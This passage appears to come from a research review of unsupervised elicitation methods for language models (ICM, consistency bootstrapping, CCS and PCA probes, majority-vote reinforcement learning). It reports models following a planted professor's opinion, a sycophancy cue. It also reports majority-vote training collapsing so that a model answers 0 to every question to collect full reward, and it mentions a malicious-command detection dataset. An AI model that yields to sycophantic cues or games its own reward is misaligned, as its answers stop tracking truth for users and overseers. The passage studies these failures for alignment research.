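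In a larger test, ICM labeled 5,000 comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at math and code. Another Claude model judged the assistants, so a preference the models share could have raised the result.

### Poems about the sun

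Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and the intended labeling always preferred that one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the concept not being salient to the model.

The intended labeling was admissible, since it never called both poems in a pair better. It might also have had high mutual predictability. If 99 labels all favor the sun, a model that detects the pattern can predict the hundredth with confidence, even if it initially assigned such a preference a low probability. If so, ICM could have failed because its search, which starts from a few random labels and extends them with the model's own predictions, never reached this labeling. Comparing the score of the sun labeling with that of the labeling ICM found would test this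 explanation.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence differently, as the joint likelihood of all the model's answers, and uses the pretrained model as the prior for choosing between labelings. This definition penalizes the sun labeling once for its unlikely preference, when the first labels reveal that preference. Mutual predictability omits this penalty because it predicts each label given all the others. The paper also describes the whole process as semi-supervised, since the model learned from human text before it labeled anything.

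*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, acknowledges that ICM gives people "limited control over the resulting model's behavior". Someone who wants poems about the sun has to mention the sun in the prompt or label some examples.

Results also vary between concepts that a prompt does describe. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. With Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 67 to 96 percent on everyday morality but only from 49 to 60 percent on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant. They suggest that weighing consequences is harder for current models.

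The test for social bias is less convincing. It combines 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, and a model makes an error when it doesn't affirm a group's right. ICM reduced the error rate from 12.0 to 4.1 percent. But a model that called every statement true would make no errors, and mutual predictability favors that kind of labeling.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of ICM matter. It measures how much each method closes the accuracy gap between the untrained model and the same model given true labels. If the two models are 50 and 70 percent accurate, a method that reaches 66 percent closes 80 percent of the gap.

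Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example came within one point of using true labels. Random labels contain no information about which answers are correct, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can find an unknown labeling.

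The best simple method combines bootstrapping with consistency. The model first labels some examples without help. Those labels go into the prompts for the next set, and this repeats once more. After each round, the method corrects labels that break a rule. With prompting alone, this closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. It closed 91 to 99 percent when Shrivastava and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own labels. The method never calculates mutual predictability, although using earlier labels to predict later ones may increase it indirectly.

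Consistency helps by correcting the model's individual guesses. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.7 and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.6. Judging each claim separately, it would call both true, but the consistency rule allows only one, so it keeps the first, which is more probable. Without using any labels, this removes a general tendency to answer "true". Fine-tuning on first guesses corrected in this way nearly matched fine-tuning on true labels on Alpaca and GSM8K.

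The consistency rule allows two labelings for every pair, and the model's guesses determine which one the method produces. If the model rates the wrong answer as more likely, enforcing consistency makes both labels wrong.

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule also leaks information about the correct answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that ICM's version groups answers by their true labels. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong, so the rule requires the model to give them all the same label. If the model labels one correctly, the rule makes it label the other three correctly too. Part of the 90.9 percent may therefore come from the true labels.

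Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about ten points when the labels were true. When the simple methods used the model's own labels, accuracy mostly didn't improve, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent. Labeling all the examples once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model learns something new from a large set of true labels that it can't learn from its own. They didn't test ICM at this size.

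They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before it had labeled all 256 examples. Someone without true labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak. ICM is also slow, because checking each new label requires predicting all the earlier ones again.

### Stress tests with rival features

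The datasets in these experiments have few obvious rivals to the truth. Canavan and colleagues built harder ones and tested three kinds of method:

- **Prompting** asks the model directly, gives it examples with random labels, or bootstraps. They used bootstrapping as a cheaper substitute for ICM.
- **Unsupervised probes** use CCS or PCA.
- **Easy-to-hard training** fits a probe on an easy task with known labels, here whether one number is larger than another, and applies it to the hard task.

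The tests with rival features used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. None of the methods let the model write out its reasoning before answering.

The first dataset has pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues picked one solution in each pair at random and made it stand out by writing that a professor had given the same answer, adding exclamation marks and other punctuation, or changing the tense.

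The professor's opinion, called a sycophancy feature, lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Most methods stayed within five points of their accuracy on the original data when the feature was punctuation, and within two points when it was tense.

A method's accuracy can drop ten points even if it has only partly learned the professor's labeling. The professor is right half the time, so a method that is normally 80 percent accurate would fall to 70 percent if it followed him on a third of the problems. Following him may also be reasonable, since professors usually know school math and the prompt gives no sign that this one is guessing.

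The other two datasets contain real text with two natural features. LIAR has political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When it was about whether the statement was factually correct, all methods except the ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions, still sorted by political leaning.

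Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the dataset's toxicity labels about as well as its explicitness labels, or better. Changing the wording of the question therefore often isn't enough to change the labeling.

### Unbalanced data and questions without a factual answer

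CCS and PCA probes assume that the correct answer is "yes" about as often as "no". If the solutions in the training set are all correct or all incorrect, normalization should remove much of the information about truth, as it does in a cluster that contains only one label.

The results on GSM8K only partly fit this argument. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on balanced data, but probes trained only on wrong solutions did as well or better. Wrong solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would still give the probe a difference to find, but Canavan and colleagues don't test this.

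Ctrl-Z, a dataset of computer commands, is closer to a real use, because people may want to detect rare attacks among mostly safe commands. Canavan and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training with the larger Llama model exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 because it doesn't use this training set. With the smaller model, easy-to-hard training reached only 0.67.

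Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues write in a summary of the work that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. Even so, the scores may overstate performance. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly separate the two groups by writing style.

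The last test mixes math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would be confident about the math and give the opinions scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the math solutions:

relative confidence = ½ Var(math) / Var(all scores).

This is 50 percent if both kinds of question have the same average score and spread, and 90 percent if the math scores are spread three times as widely around the same average. Every method without true labels for these questions stayed below 60 percent, though some ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

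CCS mainly separated math questions from political ones, a yes-or-no distinction that nobody had asked for. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels are coherent, but the questions have no true labels to check them against.

### Combining predictors and adding easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues hoped that truth might be among the first hundred or so features even if it isn't the strongest. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random or PCA directions, and chose the weights in two ways.

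Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This keeps the probes from canceling each other out, but it doesn't select for truth. If more of the probes respond to political leaning than to truth, the consensus will probably follow political leaning. The other method gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy number comparisons, so it uses some true labels to choose among the directions.

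The researchers also trained single probes on a combination of the CCS loss and the loss on the easy task. The easy labels should exclude features such as political leaning, which don't help compare numbers. They would not exclude a feature that works for both comparing numbers and agreeing with a professor.

These methods sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. PCA ensembles avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Cluster normalization had helped Laurito and colleagues with planted words, but it did not appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was the competing labeling. The solution the professor supports varies from problem to problem, so the professor's answer may not divide the examples into the clear groups that this method needs.

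### Did the winning feature win because it was salient?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation because it is more salient to the model, and that the model labeled by political leaning and toxicity for the same reason. This explanation is circular, because the only evidence that these features are more salient comes from these same results.

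Other explanations fit the same results. A small model may not know whether a political statement is accurate, but can easily recognize its political side. The prompt may also have contributed, since even the version about accuracy called the text a "political statement". The professor's opinion, unlike extra punctuation, is evidence about the answer.

If salience means the share of the variation in activations that a feature accounts for, researchers can measure it before running any of these methods. They could use labels to find the direction for each feature, calculate the variance along it, and predict which feature a method will find. They could test the prediction with CCS and bootstrapping, which choose labels in other ways, but not with PCA, which by definition chooses the direction with the most variance.

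Canavan and colleagues report indirect evidence against the idea that the professor's opinion won only because of its large variance. They rescaled all the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance, so that the strongest directions no longer dominated. If variance were the only reason, accuracy should have risen, but it fell. The evidence is weak because rescaling also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

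A ranking of features would also be informative without a separate measure if it made correct predictions. For example, if a model labels by toxicity rather than insults, and by insults rather than sexual content, it should also label by toxicity rather than sexual content. Researchers could also change one feature gradually, for instance by attributing the answer to a professor, a student or a stranger. Either test could disprove a proposed ranking, though neither would show that variance is the cause.

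The sun poems are a partial exception to the circularity, because Wen and colleagues predicted the failure. But the prompt gave the model no reason to consider the sun, so the result provides little evidence about cases where either of two features could plausibly determine the labels.

These studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly Llama 3.1 from 2024. A more capable model may represent truth more strongly, but it may also represent more rival beliefs.

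### Rewarding a model for its majority answer

Majority-vote training, a form of reinforcement learning, is a clearer case where one can predict which labeling a model will learn. The model answers the same question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward, which makes them more likely. The only constraint is that the answers to a question agree, so any answer satisfies it if the model gives that answer every time.

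Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) find in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that a model eventually settles on one answer to each multiple-choice question, often a wrong one if the question is hard. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled answers changed afterwards.

When two answers start out almost equally likely, random variation in the first samples can decide between them. If each answer has its own logit, the probability that the initial runner-up wins is approximately

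Φᶜ(g / (σ√η)).

Here g is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the step size, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. In one example with ten options, the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. By the formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15 percent, so smaller steps favor the answer with the highest initial logit.

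In a real network, changing one answer's logit also changes the others. Hwang and colleagues describe this with a matrix K, which has the same role as the matrix in Gao and Jiang's theory. Unlikely answers lose probability during training, and if K connects the leading answer to them more strongly than it connects the runner-up to them, the leading answer's logit falls with theirs. The runner-up can then win even without random variation.

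Before training, they measured K and the starting logits, simulated the training process and fixed their predictions. This avoids the circularity, since the measurements came before the outcome. On three language models, the predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A simpler law that reduced K to a single number did badly and fit the results only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large. The method covers only questions with a fixed list of one-token answers, and it predicts which answer the model will end up giving, not whether that answer is right.

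Training can still work when many labels are wrong, because all questions share the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates from majority-vote labels with those from true labels on math problems. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Even on questions where the majority was wrong, the update from the whole batch increased the expected reward for correct answers 82 percent of the time.

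The effect of wrong labels on the weights depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit, the total push is about 10 units when the directions are unrelated and 100 when they are the same. Wilson and colleagues measured this alignment separately from accuracy and found that errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. On all five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error.

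They then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing up to 30 percent at random made the update smaller but didn't change its direction. When they reversed the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer agreed with the true one. By this account, a misconception that affects many questions is more dangerous than a larger number of unrelated mistakes. Checking for such a misconception still requires true labels.

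Wilson and colleagues' result is compatible with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues found, because it concerns single updates over many different questions. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can build up when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly. Over a whole run, training on true labels still gave better majority answers on new problems.

Majority-vote training can also collapse into the trivial labeling that ICM's rules are meant to prevent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 regardless of the question. In one case, it did so after correctly calculating 68.4 grams of sugar in its written reasoning. Every sample gave 0 as the final answer, so that answer received the full reward.

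In a milder version, agreement rises more than accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found this in Qwen2.5-7B trained on competition math. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards, such as ignoring uncertain votes or intervening when the correct answer seems to be disappearing from the samples. These can delay or prevent a collapse, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.
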